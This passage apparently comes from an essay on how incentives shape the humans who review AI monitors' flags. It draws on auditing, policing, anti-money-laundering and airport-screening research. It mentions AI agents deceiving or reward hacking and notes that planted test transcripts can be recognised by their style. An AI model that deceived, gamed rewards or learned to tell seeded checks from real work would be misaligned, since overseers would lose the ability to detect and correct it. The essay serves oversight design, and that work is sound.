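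An AI monitor's measured error rates therefore depend on the people who labeled the test transcripts. When a monitor flags a transcript that METR's reviewers marked as benign, it may have made a mistake, or it may be applying a stricter standard for reward hacking than they did. In the second case, lowering the monitor's false alarm rate would mean training it to match the reviewers' standard, which is an improvement only if that standard is right.

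Using several reviewers doesn't remove the problem, because the rule for combining their votes also sets a threshold. If one of three reviewers calls a transcript deceptive, it is labeled benign under majority rule but misbehavior if a single vote is enough. A company could keep the individual votes, or ask reviewers for a score instead of a yes or no. It could then calculate a monitor's misses and false alarms under both a strict and a lenient threshold, and see whether its conclusions depend on the choice.

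## Evidence from financial auditing

Financial auditors check a company's accounts for material misstatements, which are errors or frauds large enough to mislead investors. They work under conditions much like those of someone who reviews flagged AI transcripts. Researchers have studied how auditors decide when to investigate and what happens to those who investigate and find nothing.

### Costly skepticism

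Material misstatements are rare. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a working paper by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, cites a study of 160 samples from 51 audits. Nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement, and in 90% the error was at most 0.5% of the recorded balance. The auditors in the working paper's own experiment had almost three years of experience on average, and 26% of them had never found a material misstatement.

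Red flags are much more common. An auditor might notice, for example, that a company reports rising sales while its number of customers is falling. The company may have invented some of the sales, or its remaining customers may be buying more. Joe Brazel, the accounting professor who led much of this research, says in NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* that most red flags have innocent explanations. Investigating a red flag can push the audit over budget, delay other work and annoy the client.

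Brazel and colleagues use the term "costly skepticism" for cases where the evidence justified suspicion, but investigating used up resources and found nothing wrong. For example, a reviewer of AI agents might spend a day investigating a suspicious test deletion, delay a colleague's launch, and conclude that the test really was outdated.

When real cases are rare and a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in the earlier worked example, most justified suspicions turn out to be wrong. A well-placed threshold therefore usually produces costly skepticism, and a firm that treats fruitless investigations as mistakes pushes its auditors toward a threshold that is too high.

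### How supervisors rate an investigation that finds nothing

Some firms seem to treat investigations that find no misstatement as mistakes. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016), experienced auditors evaluated a subordinate who had noticed a red flag and investigated it. The subordinate's skepticism was equally appropriate in every version of the case, but the investigation found a misstatement in some versions and a reasonable explanation in others. Evaluators gave significantly lower ratings when there was no misstatement, which the researchers call the outcome effect.

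In *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, Schaefer and Brazel report that the effect remained when the subordinate kept the supervisor informed, and even when the evaluator had approved the investigation. Junior auditors also expect to be marked down, which can discourage them from starting an investigation.

People also judge decisions by their results in many settings outside auditing. Baron and Hershey (1988) asked participants to rate the thinking behind medical decisions and gambles, and told them everything the decision maker had known. Participants still rated the thinking as better when the result was good, although those who were asked said that results shouldn't count. A result can be fair evidence of good judgment when a supervisor doesn't know what information a subordinate had, but these participants had the same information as the decision maker.

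The bias also appears outside the laboratory. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses, in which the players had presumably performed about equally well. Coaches rated players sharply lower after the losses, and player turnover tripled. The bias was stronger when the objective measures behind a rating were less complete. This is a concern for AI oversight, where managers have few objective measures of a reviewer's work.

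Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested a way to reduce the outcome effect. They reasoned that supervisors might be reacting to the budget overrun, so they had the audit's budget file state that justified skepticism had caused the overrun. The outcome effect appeared in all three of their studies, and the note didn't reduce it. Brown and Millar (2023), in *A matter of perspective*, had more success with perspective-taking, in which people consider a situation from someone else's position. A firm could also have supervisors rate the decision to investigate before anyone knows the result.

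### Penalty or missing reward

The gap between the two ratings in these experiments doesn't by itself show that supervisors penalize auditors for finding nothing. In *Reexamining the Outcome Effect*, Marshall, Mullis and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments with practicing auditors that separated the decision to investigate, the result and the budget overrun. They found the same gap, but concluded that supervisors reward auditors who find a misstatement and don't penalize those who find nothing. Supervisors also didn't penalize the budget overrun when auditors found nothing.

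Invented ratings show how both accounts can fit the same gap.

| | Investigates and finds a misstatement | Investigates and finds nothing | Doesn't investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors penalize finding nothing | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Supervisors only reward finding something | +3 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is 3 points in both rows, but the rows give auditors different incentives. Suppose the extra work of an investigation feels as bad to the auditor as losing 0.3 points. An auditor who cares only about ratings and effort will then investigate when the chance of a misstatement is above 43% in the first row, and above 10% in the second. So it matters which account is right, but it is hard to be sure because each is supported by only one set of experiments.

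Even on the more optimistic account, this auditor won't investigate a typical red flag under either set of ratings if only 5% of flags are real. Rewarding people only when they find something therefore works poorly when real problems are rare.

Some supervisors do reward costly skepticism. In a survey in the working paper, 127 experienced auditors rated a subordinate who had investigated a mismatch between sales and other measures, gone over budget and strained relations with the client. It turned out that the client had moved some operations overseas, which explained the mismatch. The auditors gave higher ratings if they thought their own supervisor would approve of the investigation, or if they were used to consulting their supervisors.

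A journal published what appears to be the same survey in 2024, with partly different results. NC State's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors* reports that three of the 19 variables considered had strong links to rewarding skepticism. One was a tendency to suspend judgment, which is part of a skeptical personality, though the working paper had found no effect of skeptical personality as a whole. With 19 variables, about one would pass the usual test of significance by chance, so the findings that appear in both versions, on the boss's expected approval and on consultation, are more trustworthy.

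### When a reward backfires

A single reward for skepticism that finds nothing can make auditors less skeptical, even though rewarding such skepticism is the obvious remedy. In the working paper's experiment, 112 audit seniors from an international accounting firm imagined that they were in their first year on the audit of a manufacturer. They read that they had questioned the client's accounting for some of its assets, and that the extra work had found nothing, irritated the client and gone over budget. Half then read that their manager had rated this work "Exceeded Expectations", which was the reward. The other half read "Met Expectations".

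Next, the auditors checked the sales of Madison's sporting goods unit. Reported sales had grown by 9%, but measures such as the numbers of customers and employees had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the version. The auditors knew that further testing would probably go over budget and that the client would resent it if it proved unnecessary. The main outcome, based on 110 of the auditors, was whether they asked for more work before accepting the sales figure.

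| Red flag | Asked for more work, no earlier reward | Asked for more work, earlier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Minor (1% fall) | 35% | 45% |
| Moderate (21% fall) | 50% | 53% |
| Severe (41% fall) | 70% | 44% |
| All versions | 53% | 47% |

Rewarded auditors weren't noticeably less skeptical overall, but unlike the others, they didn't respond to the severity of the red flag. The largest gap, in the severe version, is between 14 of 20 auditors and 8 of 18, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. But what the auditors planned to tell their manager showed a similar pattern. Without the reward, 31% would have mentioned a minor red flag and 79% a severe one, compared with 44% and 53% with the reward.

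The rewarded auditors did see the problem, since both groups rated the evidence as more inconsistent when the red flags were more severe. In the unrewarded group, auditors who saw more inconsistency were more likely to act, with a correlation of 0.37, but in the rewarded group the correlation was −0.06. *Duality in skepticism* (Blum and Hatfield, 2025) likewise treats skeptical judgment and skeptical action as separate.

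Measuring discrimination from people's decisions can therefore be misleading. If we treat the severe version as misbehavior and the minor one as innocent, d′ is about 0.9 for the unrewarded auditors and zero for the rewarded ones. A manager who saw only those numbers might train the rewarded auditors to recognize red flags, even though they could already do so.

Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer explain the result with prospect theory, which holds that people avoid risks when they feel they are ahead. Auditors know that firms rarely reward costly skepticism, so a reward feels like luck that won't be repeated. The reward also improves their standing against their peers, and another fruitless investigation could undo that gain. They therefore become less willing to risk investigating again.

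Some of the data fit this explanation. Asked what rank such evaluations would give them on a 10-point scale, rewarded auditors answered 8.65 on average and the others 4.90. Auditors who gave higher ranks were less likely to ask for more work. The reward didn't make auditors feel more motivated to be skeptical. The researchers estimate that if the reward hadn't changed how auditors saw their rank, 75% of those rewarded would have asked for more work, instead of 47%. That estimate is shaky, because the experiment randomly assigned the reward but not the auditors' beliefs about their rank. The question about rank also came close to asking auditors which evaluation they had received.

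The published version, *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2022), reports three experiments and gives the explanation a better test. The second experiment involved 36 professional auditors and 52 graduate students in accounting, according to NC State. The reward again made the professionals less skeptical, but it made the students more likely to follow up on red flags. The students weren't surprised by the reward, presumably because they hadn't yet learned how rarely firms give one.

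In the third experiment, about half of the 71 accounting students read that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism. These students identified and investigated red flags more often than the others, so rewards seem to work when people expect them to continue.

The working paper had weaker evidence for this point because it relied on what auditors said about their own managers. Those who said their managers would reward costly skepticism felt more motivated to be skeptical and were more likely to ask for more audit work. But the one-off reward still had a harmful effect, even among these auditors. The published experiment is stronger because it assigned the supportive supervisor at random. However, its participants were students who, unlike the people a firm would need to persuade, hadn't spent years learning that fruitless investigations go unrewarded.

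The two versions also differ in how they summarize the first experiment. According to NC State's account of the published paper, rewarded auditors were less likely to act on red flags. This is true of the severe version of the case but hardly of the experiment as a whole.

For an AI company, the practical risk is that occasional rewards could discourage investigation. If a manager rewards one reviewer for a careful investigation that found nothing, and everyone knows this is unusual, the reviewer may decide not to risk another investigation that might also find nothing.

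### Warning that a company may fail

Only the auditor, the supervisor and the client see the skepticism in these experiments. A going-concern opinion is public, which makes it more like an accusation. Auditors have to decide whether there is substantial doubt that a client can stay in business, usually for another year, and if there is, they say so in their report on the accounts.

Researchers can check these warnings against whether the companies later failed. A 2013 research review by Elizabeth Carson and colleagues found that roughly 80% to 90% of companies that received a warning didn't fail in the following year, and that roughly 40% to 50% of companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their last report. If a warning to a company that survived counts as a false accusation, precision is 10% to 20% and recall is 50% to 60%.

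Auditors' weakest warnings must be less likely to come true than their average one. These figures therefore imply that auditors set their threshold for warning as if a missed failure were more than four times as bad as an unnecessary warning, or more than nine times as bad if only 10% of warnings come true. But they may not believe a missed failure is that much worse. The laboratory experiments found that people adjust too little for how rare an event is, which would also produce many unnecessary warnings.

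Some warnings counted as false alarms because the company survived may also have been justified. The auditor reports substantial doubt, and a company with a 30% chance of failing may deserve a warning even though it will probably survive. The warning can also change the outcome. It may scare off lenders and help push a weak company into bankruptcy, which makes the auditor look right, or prompt the owners to raise money in time, which makes the auditor look wrong. Similarly, an accusation against an AI system could look wrong if the developer responds by restricting the system and the predicted harm never happens.

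Auditors also risk losing clients when they issue warnings. Carey, Geiger and O'Connell (2008) studied Australian companies in financial distress and found that companies were more likely to change auditors after receiving a first going-concern warning. Boyle (2024) notes that in many countries a committee of the company's board officially chooses the auditor, but managers still have a lot of influence, and the committee asks them for feedback on the audit.

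Auditors' willingness to warn has also shifted with the consequences of failing to warn. In 1995 the United States made it harder for investors to bring securities lawsuits, including suits against auditors. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan found that companies that went bankrupt after this change were less likely to have received a warning from their auditors first. Enron collapsed in late 2001, its auditor Arthur Andersen was destroyed, and a stricter law on corporate accounting followed in 2002. Geiger, Raghunandan and Dasaratha Rama found that, after these events, bankrupt companies were more likely to have received a warning.

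Both changes are in the direction the cost-ratio rule predicts. But these comparisons cover only companies that failed, so they measure missed failures and not unnecessary warnings. Auditors who catch more failures may have lowered their threshold for issuing a warning, or they may have become better at recognizing a company in trouble, and after Enron they had reasons to do both. The scandals also brought new rules, press attention and auditors' fear for their firms' survival at the same time, so we can't attribute the higher rate of warnings to liability alone.

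### From clients to colleagues

No one in these studies judged an AI system. The outcome effect probably carries over best to AI oversight, because it concerns how supervisors rate people and doesn't depend on what those people were investigating. It could be stronger there. An auditor can often settle a question about sales with invoices and bank records, but a reviewer may never find out whether an agent meant to deceive. A manager might then treat an unresolved case as if the reviewer had found nothing.

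Pressure from clients applies less directly to people who review AI behavior. An auditor who issues a warning may lose a client. A reviewer employed by an AI company doesn't face that risk, but may be judging a product that funds their salary and that their colleagues are waiting to launch. Nobody has measured which pressure is stronger. Outside evaluators are closer to auditors, since they often need a developer's permission to test its models. An experiment in India found that auditors' reports change with who chooses and pays them.

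Auditors also have safeguards that people who review AI behavior mostly lack. Professional standards require auditors to be skeptical, inspectors check their files, and investors can sue them over problems they miss. Schaefer and Brazel summarize a survey in which inspections and reviews of auditors' work increased skepticism, while tight time budgets and excessive paperwork reduced it. In another survey they describe, auditors said they often worked so many hours that quality suffered. A reviewer with a long queue of flagged AI transcripts faces similar time pressure, usually without inspections to counter it.

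One recent experiment more closely resembles reviewing an AI monitor's flags. In the study, described by NC State (2025), 173 practitioners used a data analysis tool that turned up a red flag for fraud. Of those who had developed the tool themselves, 54% said that more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the client's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. People who review flagged transcripts will often have inherited the monitor too, and may also be less likely to act on its flags.

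The figure was 34% with a memo explaining how the tool was developed, compared with 26% without it. If the groups were about equal in size, chance could easily account for the 8-point difference, though Brazel calls it good news. Involving reviewers in building and testing the monitor might help more, though the experiment doesn't show whether the developers acted because they understood the tool better or because they felt responsible for what it found.

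## Incentives for monitors and auditors

The auditing research suggests that ratings and rewards can discourage people from acting on suspicions that the evidence supports. To correct this, an organization has to make a false accusation as bad for the reviewer, relative to a missed case, as it is for the organization, so that the reviewer flags the cases the organization would want flagged. The reviewer also has to have enough at stake to make careful reading worth the effort.

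### Correcting the cost ratio

Suppose a false alarm costs an AI company 1 unit and a miss costs it 100. Reviewers should then flag any case that is at least 1% likely to be misbehavior, according to the threshold formula. But a reviewer who personally loses 1 unit per false alarm and gains only 10 from catching a real case will flag only cases that are more than 9% likely to be misbehavior. This difference cut the share of misbehavior caught from 84% to 44% in the earlier worked example, which had a base rate of 1% and a d′ of 2.

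The company can restore the 1:100 ratio by cutting the reviewer's loss from a false alarm to 0.1, or by raising the stake in a real case to 100. The last column of the table shows the reviewer's average gain in the worked example from reading a record, compared with passing or flagging everything unread.

| | Loss per false alarm | Stake in each real case | Flags above | Gain from reading a record |
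|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current incentives | 1 | 10 | 9% | 0.03 |
| Smaller loss | 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 0.07 |
| Larger stake | 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.67 |

If reading a record carefully takes effort worth 0.2 units to the reviewer, only the larger stake makes it worthwhile. Real reviewers also read carefully because they are conscientious or supervised. Still, if a company only removes the penalty for false alarms, its reviewers may have the right threshold for reporting misbehavior but little reason to read carefully.

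Raising a monitor's stake in catching misbehavior is difficult. The company could pay a bonus for each confirmed case, but paying per finding creates other problems. It could instead penalize misses, but most are never discovered. If the company discovers only 5% of misses, it would need a penalty of 90/0.05, or 1,800 units, to add 90 units to the expected stake. Few people would accept a job on those terms, and employers can rarely impose a penalty harsher than dismissal.

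The right penalty also depends on the share of misses the company discovers, which nobody knows well. If the company discovers 10% of them, a penalty of 1,800 raises the expected stake to 190 and lowers the reviewer's threshold to about 0.5%. If it discovers 1%, the stake is only 28 and the threshold is about 3.4%. It is better to find more of the misses. A company that rechecked enough dismissed cases to find half of its misses could use a penalty of 180.

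Even a correctly calculated payment may not shift people's thresholds far enough. When payoffs changed in the dot-counting experiments, participants moved their thresholds only about a third of the way to the best one.

### When only false alarms have consequences

The Los Angeles police are a large example of what can happen when an organization increases the personal consequences of one kind of error but not the other. In the late 1990s, investigators found that officers in an anti-gang unit in the Rampart area had committed crimes including a bank robbery and the theft of cocaine from an evidence room. In 1998 the department began sending every complaint against an officer to its internal investigators. In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) studied how officers responded.

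Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998, and the number upheld rose from 539 to 1,372. The department dismissed 60 officers for misconduct in 1998, up from about 13 a year. An officer with an open complaint couldn't be promoted or transferred, and investigations took almost nine months on average in 1999, so even a baseless complaint could delay a career. In a 1999 survey, 80% of officers feared punishment for an honest mistake.

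By 2002, the number of arrests per reported crime had fallen by 40%. Officers called their new habit "drive and wave", because they stayed in their patrol cars and avoided contact. In November 2002, the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, mainly because the backlog had become unmanageable. Arrests per crime returned to their 1998 level by 2006.

A change in the city, such as less public cooperation with the police after the scandal, could also have reduced arrests. But the arrest rate hardly changed at the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices neighboring areas and didn't change its rules. Most of the drop came in 2000, well after the scandal broke, which fits the time officers would have needed to see colleagues punished. Prendergast considers the 2002 change especially informative because the department didn't publicize it, so the public couldn't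 have reacted to it. However, William Bratton, a police chief known for favoring active policing, took over in the same months, which could explain part of the recovery.

It is also unclear how many of the missing arrests should have happened. Some may have been false accusations or involved illegal force, which the reform was meant to prevent. After the department relaxed the rules, officers used force about 35% more often per serious crime, and from 2007 to 2009 the department upheld none of 800 complaints of racial profiling. However, homicides rose 49% between 1998 and 2002, while staying level in the sheriff's areas. Prendergast thinks the fall in arrests contributed to the rise, but cautions that the two areas had different trends beforehand.

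Prendergast attributes the withdrawal to differences in who can complain. A suspect knows about rough treatment or a wrongful arrest, but a crime victim can rarely tell whether an officer failed to investigate. In early 2005, only 9 of 71 upheld complaints for neglect of duty concerned a failure to investigate properly. People who oversee AI also hear mostly about their false alarms.

The arrest figures don't show whether officers wanted stronger evidence before making an arrest or spent less effort looking for it, but "drive and wave" suggests that many avoided gathering evidence at all. Reviewers at an AI company would be doing the same if they skimmed transcripts to avoid having to decide about a suspicious one. Prendergast suggests randomly checking unsolved cases to see whether officers followed up. A company could do the same with dismissed transcripts.

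### When only misses have consequences

Banks have the opposite incentives when they look for money laundering. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, and they risk large fines if they fail to report one that turns out to be criminal. Riggs Bank, for example, was fined $25 million in 2004. Banks face no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how these rules can make reports useless.

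In the model, a bank sees an imperfect signal about each transaction and chooses whether to report it, but can't convey how suspicious it is. The government investigates some transactions and fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank didn't report. In an invented example, 10% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 80% of the time. A transaction with a bad signal has a 31% chance of being laundering, and one with a good signal has a 2.7% chance. The example also assumes that a report costs the bank 1 unit and that the government discovers a tenth of unreported laundering.

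| Fine | Expected fine for not reporting, bad signal | Expected fine for not reporting, good signal | What the bank reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.27 | Transactions with a bad signal |
| 1,000 | 31 | 2.7 | Everything |

With the smaller fine, 31% of reported transactions are laundering. With the larger fine, 10% are, the same share as among all transactions, so the reports no longer help the government decide where to look.

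Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of 2 units would stop the bank from reporting transactions with a good signal, even if the fine stayed at 1,000. In the model, fines should also fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more and discovers more unreported cases, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank. An AI company that improves its search for missed misbehavior should also reconsider its penalty for each miss.

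American data fit the model. In the decade before the paper, fines and reports both rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, while prosecutions fell and estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. But the Patriot Act also changed other parts of enforcement, so larger fines may not be the only cause.

Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially when the authorities followed it with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. In the Netherlands, reports became fewer and better after a rule change that brought more reports of lower quality elsewhere. More pressure to report therefore doesn't always produce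 worthless reports. An inspector can see whether a bank investigates carefully, whereas a fine for a missed case gives the bank a reason to report even without investigating.

### Protecting honest false alarms

A company can reduce reviewers' personal risk from false alarms by promising not to hold them against anyone who acted in good faith. This would have helped the Los Angeles officers who feared punishment for honest mistakes. But if reviewers lose almost nothing from a false alarm, their best threshold for reporting falls close to zero, and the company may get a flood of reports, as the government did from the banks.

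A promise also doesn't stop colleagues from resenting someone who delayed their work. Someone also has to decide whether a false alarm was made in good faith, and if that inquiry takes months and blocks a promotion, it is a punishment even when it clears the reviewer, as it was for the police. The company could limit this by giving the decision to someone outside the delayed team and setting a short deadline.

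To rate a reviewer fairly, a supervisor should judge the reviewer by the evidence available at the time. Supervisors who know what an investigation found tend to let it influence their rating, so the reviewer could write down the evidence and the estimated probability of misbehavior before anyone investigates. A second person could then assess that note without knowing the outcome.

The weakness of this method is that a reviewer who barely looked has little evidence to write down. If a transcript contained a clear lie on its last page and the reviewer stopped halfway, they could honestly write that they saw nothing suspicious, and dismissing the case would look reasonable. The assessor therefore has to read the original transcript, at least in a random sample of cases, and judge what a careful reviewer would have found. This takes about as long as reviewing the case again.

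### Seeded cases

Planting records with known answers makes misses much easier to discover. A reviewer who can't tell planted records from real ones has to check both carefully. If half of the bad records a reviewer sees are planted, and the company notices every planted one the reviewer misses, a penalty of 180 for missing a planted record adds 90 to the expected stake. Without planted records, the same increase took a penalty of 1,800.

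Airports have used this method for years. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives or bombs onto about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When screeners press a button to report something, the machine immediately shows whether the item was a projection. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who detect too few projections, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their results.

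*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It also analyzed nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who detected more projections also did better on the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in projection score.

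But the scores need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 projections per screener in half a year, 0.8 required 214, and 0.9 required 481. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener. The number of projections needed grew over the four years as the average score rose, probably because more screeners came close to the maximum and their scores differed less.

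These numbers are a problem for AI companies, whose reviewers read few transcripts. At Anthropic, people read about 50 flagged transcripts a week. If 3% of those were planted, a single reviewer who read all of them would need more than a year to see 100 planted ones. If the company added 25 planted transcripts a week, the reviewer would see 100 in a month, but a third of the transcripts they read would be planted. A company could more easily use planted cases to measure the whole team than to decide individual reviewers' pay or penalties.

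The airport scores also omit false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate false alarm rates because the machines counted mistakes together with bags that screeners rightly stopped for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. Some airport systems insert whole images of bags, including harmless ones, which makes false alarms measurable. AI companies could do the same by planting innocent transcripts that look suspicious.

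Reviewers might also learn to recognize the planted cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images, and 34% of the images appeared to contain a flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in trays and 8% for items projected onto bags. A reviewer who recognizes synthetic transcripts by their style could score well on them while missing real misbehavior.

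### Separating flags from accusations

A reviewer may hesitate to flag a case if flagging it means accusing a colleague's model. The company can make flagging easier by having one person flag cases and another investigate and decide whether to accuse. The first reviewer can then flag cases on weak evidence, since the investigator will require strong evidence before making an accusation.

Separating flagging from investigation fails if flaggers are rated by how many of their flags the investigator confirms. In the worked example, only 5% of a well-placed reviewer's flags were right. A manager who saw the other 95% rejected might tell the reviewer to be more careful, and the reviewer would then flag only what seemed likely to meet the investigator's high threshold. The company should instead judge flaggers by their performance on planted cases or by whether each suspicion justified an investigation.

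Splitting the job can also make each person feel less responsible. The flagger may read less carefully because an investigator will check the case, while the investigator may assume that anything important would have come with a stronger warning. In the fraud experiment described earlier, people who had inherited a data analysis tool were about half as likely to pursue its red flag as those who had built it. An investigator might likewise be less likely to pursue a flag that someone else raised.

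### Paying for honest probabilities

A company could also ask reviewers how likely misbehavior is and apply the cutoff itself. A reported probability of 5% would be enough to start an investigation at a cost ratio of 1:100, but not to make a public accusation. If the costs changed, the company could change its cutoffs without retraining anyone. Reporting probabilities would also avoid part of the problem in Takáts's model, because the recipient could investigate the most suspicious cases first.

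The reviewer needs a reason to report honestly. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives people their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to

(r − y)²

Here r is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the AI misbehaved and 0 if it didn't. If the reviewer believes the probability is q, the expected penalty for reporting r is

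q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The reviewer can't change the last term, which depends only on q. The term (r − q)² is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise, so an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. A reviewer who believes the probability is 30% but reports 10% adds 0.04 to the expected penalty.

The proof assumes that the reviewer cares only about the score. Suppose a report above 1% triggers an investigation that would reduce the reviewer's goodwill with colleagues by 1 unit. A reviewer who thinks the probability of misbehavior is 3% can avoid the investigation by reporting just under 1%, which adds only about (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004, to the expected penalty. The company would have to multiply all the scores by 2,500 to offset the lost goodwill. The penalty for a confident report that turned out to be wrong could then be nearly 2,500 units. The Brier score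 therefore gives the weakest incentive for honesty at small probabilities, which matter most when misbehavior is rare and misses are very harmful.

A logarithmic score gives a stronger incentive in this range. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reviewer gave to what happened. Reporting 1% instead of 3% adds about 0.013, roughly 33 times as much as under the Brier score. But a reviewer who reports 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so a company would have to set a minimum report above 0%.

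Scoring also requires knowing what happened. Suppose the company confirms only 5% of misbehavior and counts the rest as innocent. A reviewer who believes misbehavior is 40% likely expects a finding of guilt only 2% of the time, so reporting 2% gives the best expected score. The company can avoid this by thoroughly investigating a random sample of cases, regardless of what the reviewer reported, and scoring only those. Even then, some investigations won't establish whether an agent meant to deceive, so planted cases may be the only ones with a certain answer.

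Even people who report their confidence honestly may give an inaccurate probability, because confidence shifted with the payoffs in the experiment with tilted patches. Researchers have seldom studied how pay affects people who make decisions with AI. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on online workers who made decisions with AI help. Of the 88 that described parts of their payment scheme, 41 mentioned only base pay, with no performance bonus.

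### Auditors who don't depend on the company they audit

The best evidence that better incentives can make auditors more truthful comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each factory had to hire and pay an auditor to measure its pollution three times a year and report it to the regulator. An auditor who reported violations risked losing the client. Some factories paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors sometimes skipped the measurements.

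In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with about 24,000 under the old system.
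- Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20% of the measured sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Back-checks at plants under the old system showed that auditors had underreported pollution. For airborne particles, 59% of the back-checks exceeded the legal limit, but only 7% of the auditors' readings did. The auditors reported 73% of the plants as just below the limit, low enough to look compliant but not too good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance.

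The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants with the new incentives, so the improvement can't have come just from hiring better auditors. On average, the auditors still reported slightly less pollution than the back-checks found, so the improvement didn't come from exaggeration either.

Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average at the plants with the new system. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The estimate also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard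 deviations.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers didn't randomize it separately. The changes may also depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would be less effective if lenient auditors still got more clients. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

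### What AI evaluators could copy

A regulator could collect fees from AI developers and use them to pay evaluators a fixed price, assigning each evaluator at random from an approved list. The list would be short because few organizations can test the most advanced models, and developers would have to give the assigned evaluator access to confidential systems. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests.

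Repeating tests would expose evaluators who hadn't run them or had misreported the results. It would do less to settle whether a model deceived anyone, because a second evaluator who reads the same transcript can only offer another opinion, while Gujarat's engineers could measure particles against a legal limit. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then reward them for agreeing with whoever checks their work.

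No arrangement from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine these parts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent organizations audit AI developers, with public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on the other services auditors can sell to those developers, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. AB 1405, a California bill on AI auditors, would also restrict such moves, according to a State Assembly analysis. The state's legislature has passed another bill, SB 813, which requires the state to certify independent organizations to test frontier models by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

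These measures could remove obvious conflicts of interest, but Gujarat's old system had similar safeguards and its audit reports were still unreliable. It certified auditors, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke the certification of anyone who filed a false report. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings.

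Outside investigators of AI depend on developers for resources as well as access. The Next Web reports that METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack involving OpenAI's agents. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. None of this shows that METR softened its findings, and it might not have been able to do the work without the credits. A central fund could have paid for the computing, but METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission to see the records.

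## Incentives for red teamers and outside reporters

Employed reviewers often have more to lose from a false alarm than from a miss, while people paid per finding have more to lose from a miss. For example, in a bug bounty, a company offers to pay anyone who reports a security flaw in its software, and AI companies now run similar programs for failures of their models. An outsider who submits a baseless report usually loses only the time spent writing it, but the company's staff also have to spend time checking it.

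### When a report is worth submitting

Let p be the reporter's estimate of the chance that a finding is valid, B the bounty, c the cost of writing the report, and F the penalty for an invalid one. Submitting gains the reporter pB − (1 − p)F − c on average, which is positive when

p > (F + c) / (B + F)

With a bounty of $10,000, the cutoff depends on the other two amounts as follows.

| Cost of writing | Penalty if invalid | Worth submitting above |
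|---|---|---|
| $50 | None | 0.5% |
| $1 (AI writes it) | None | 0.01% |
| $50 | $500 | 5.2% |
| $1 (AI writes it) | $500 | 4.8% |

The $500 could be a deposit that the company keeps if the report is invalid. Cheap writing lowers the cutoff fiftyfold without a deposit, but hardly changes it with one. Cutting the bounty helps much less, since halving it when reports cost $1 only raises the cutoff from 0.01% to 0.02%.

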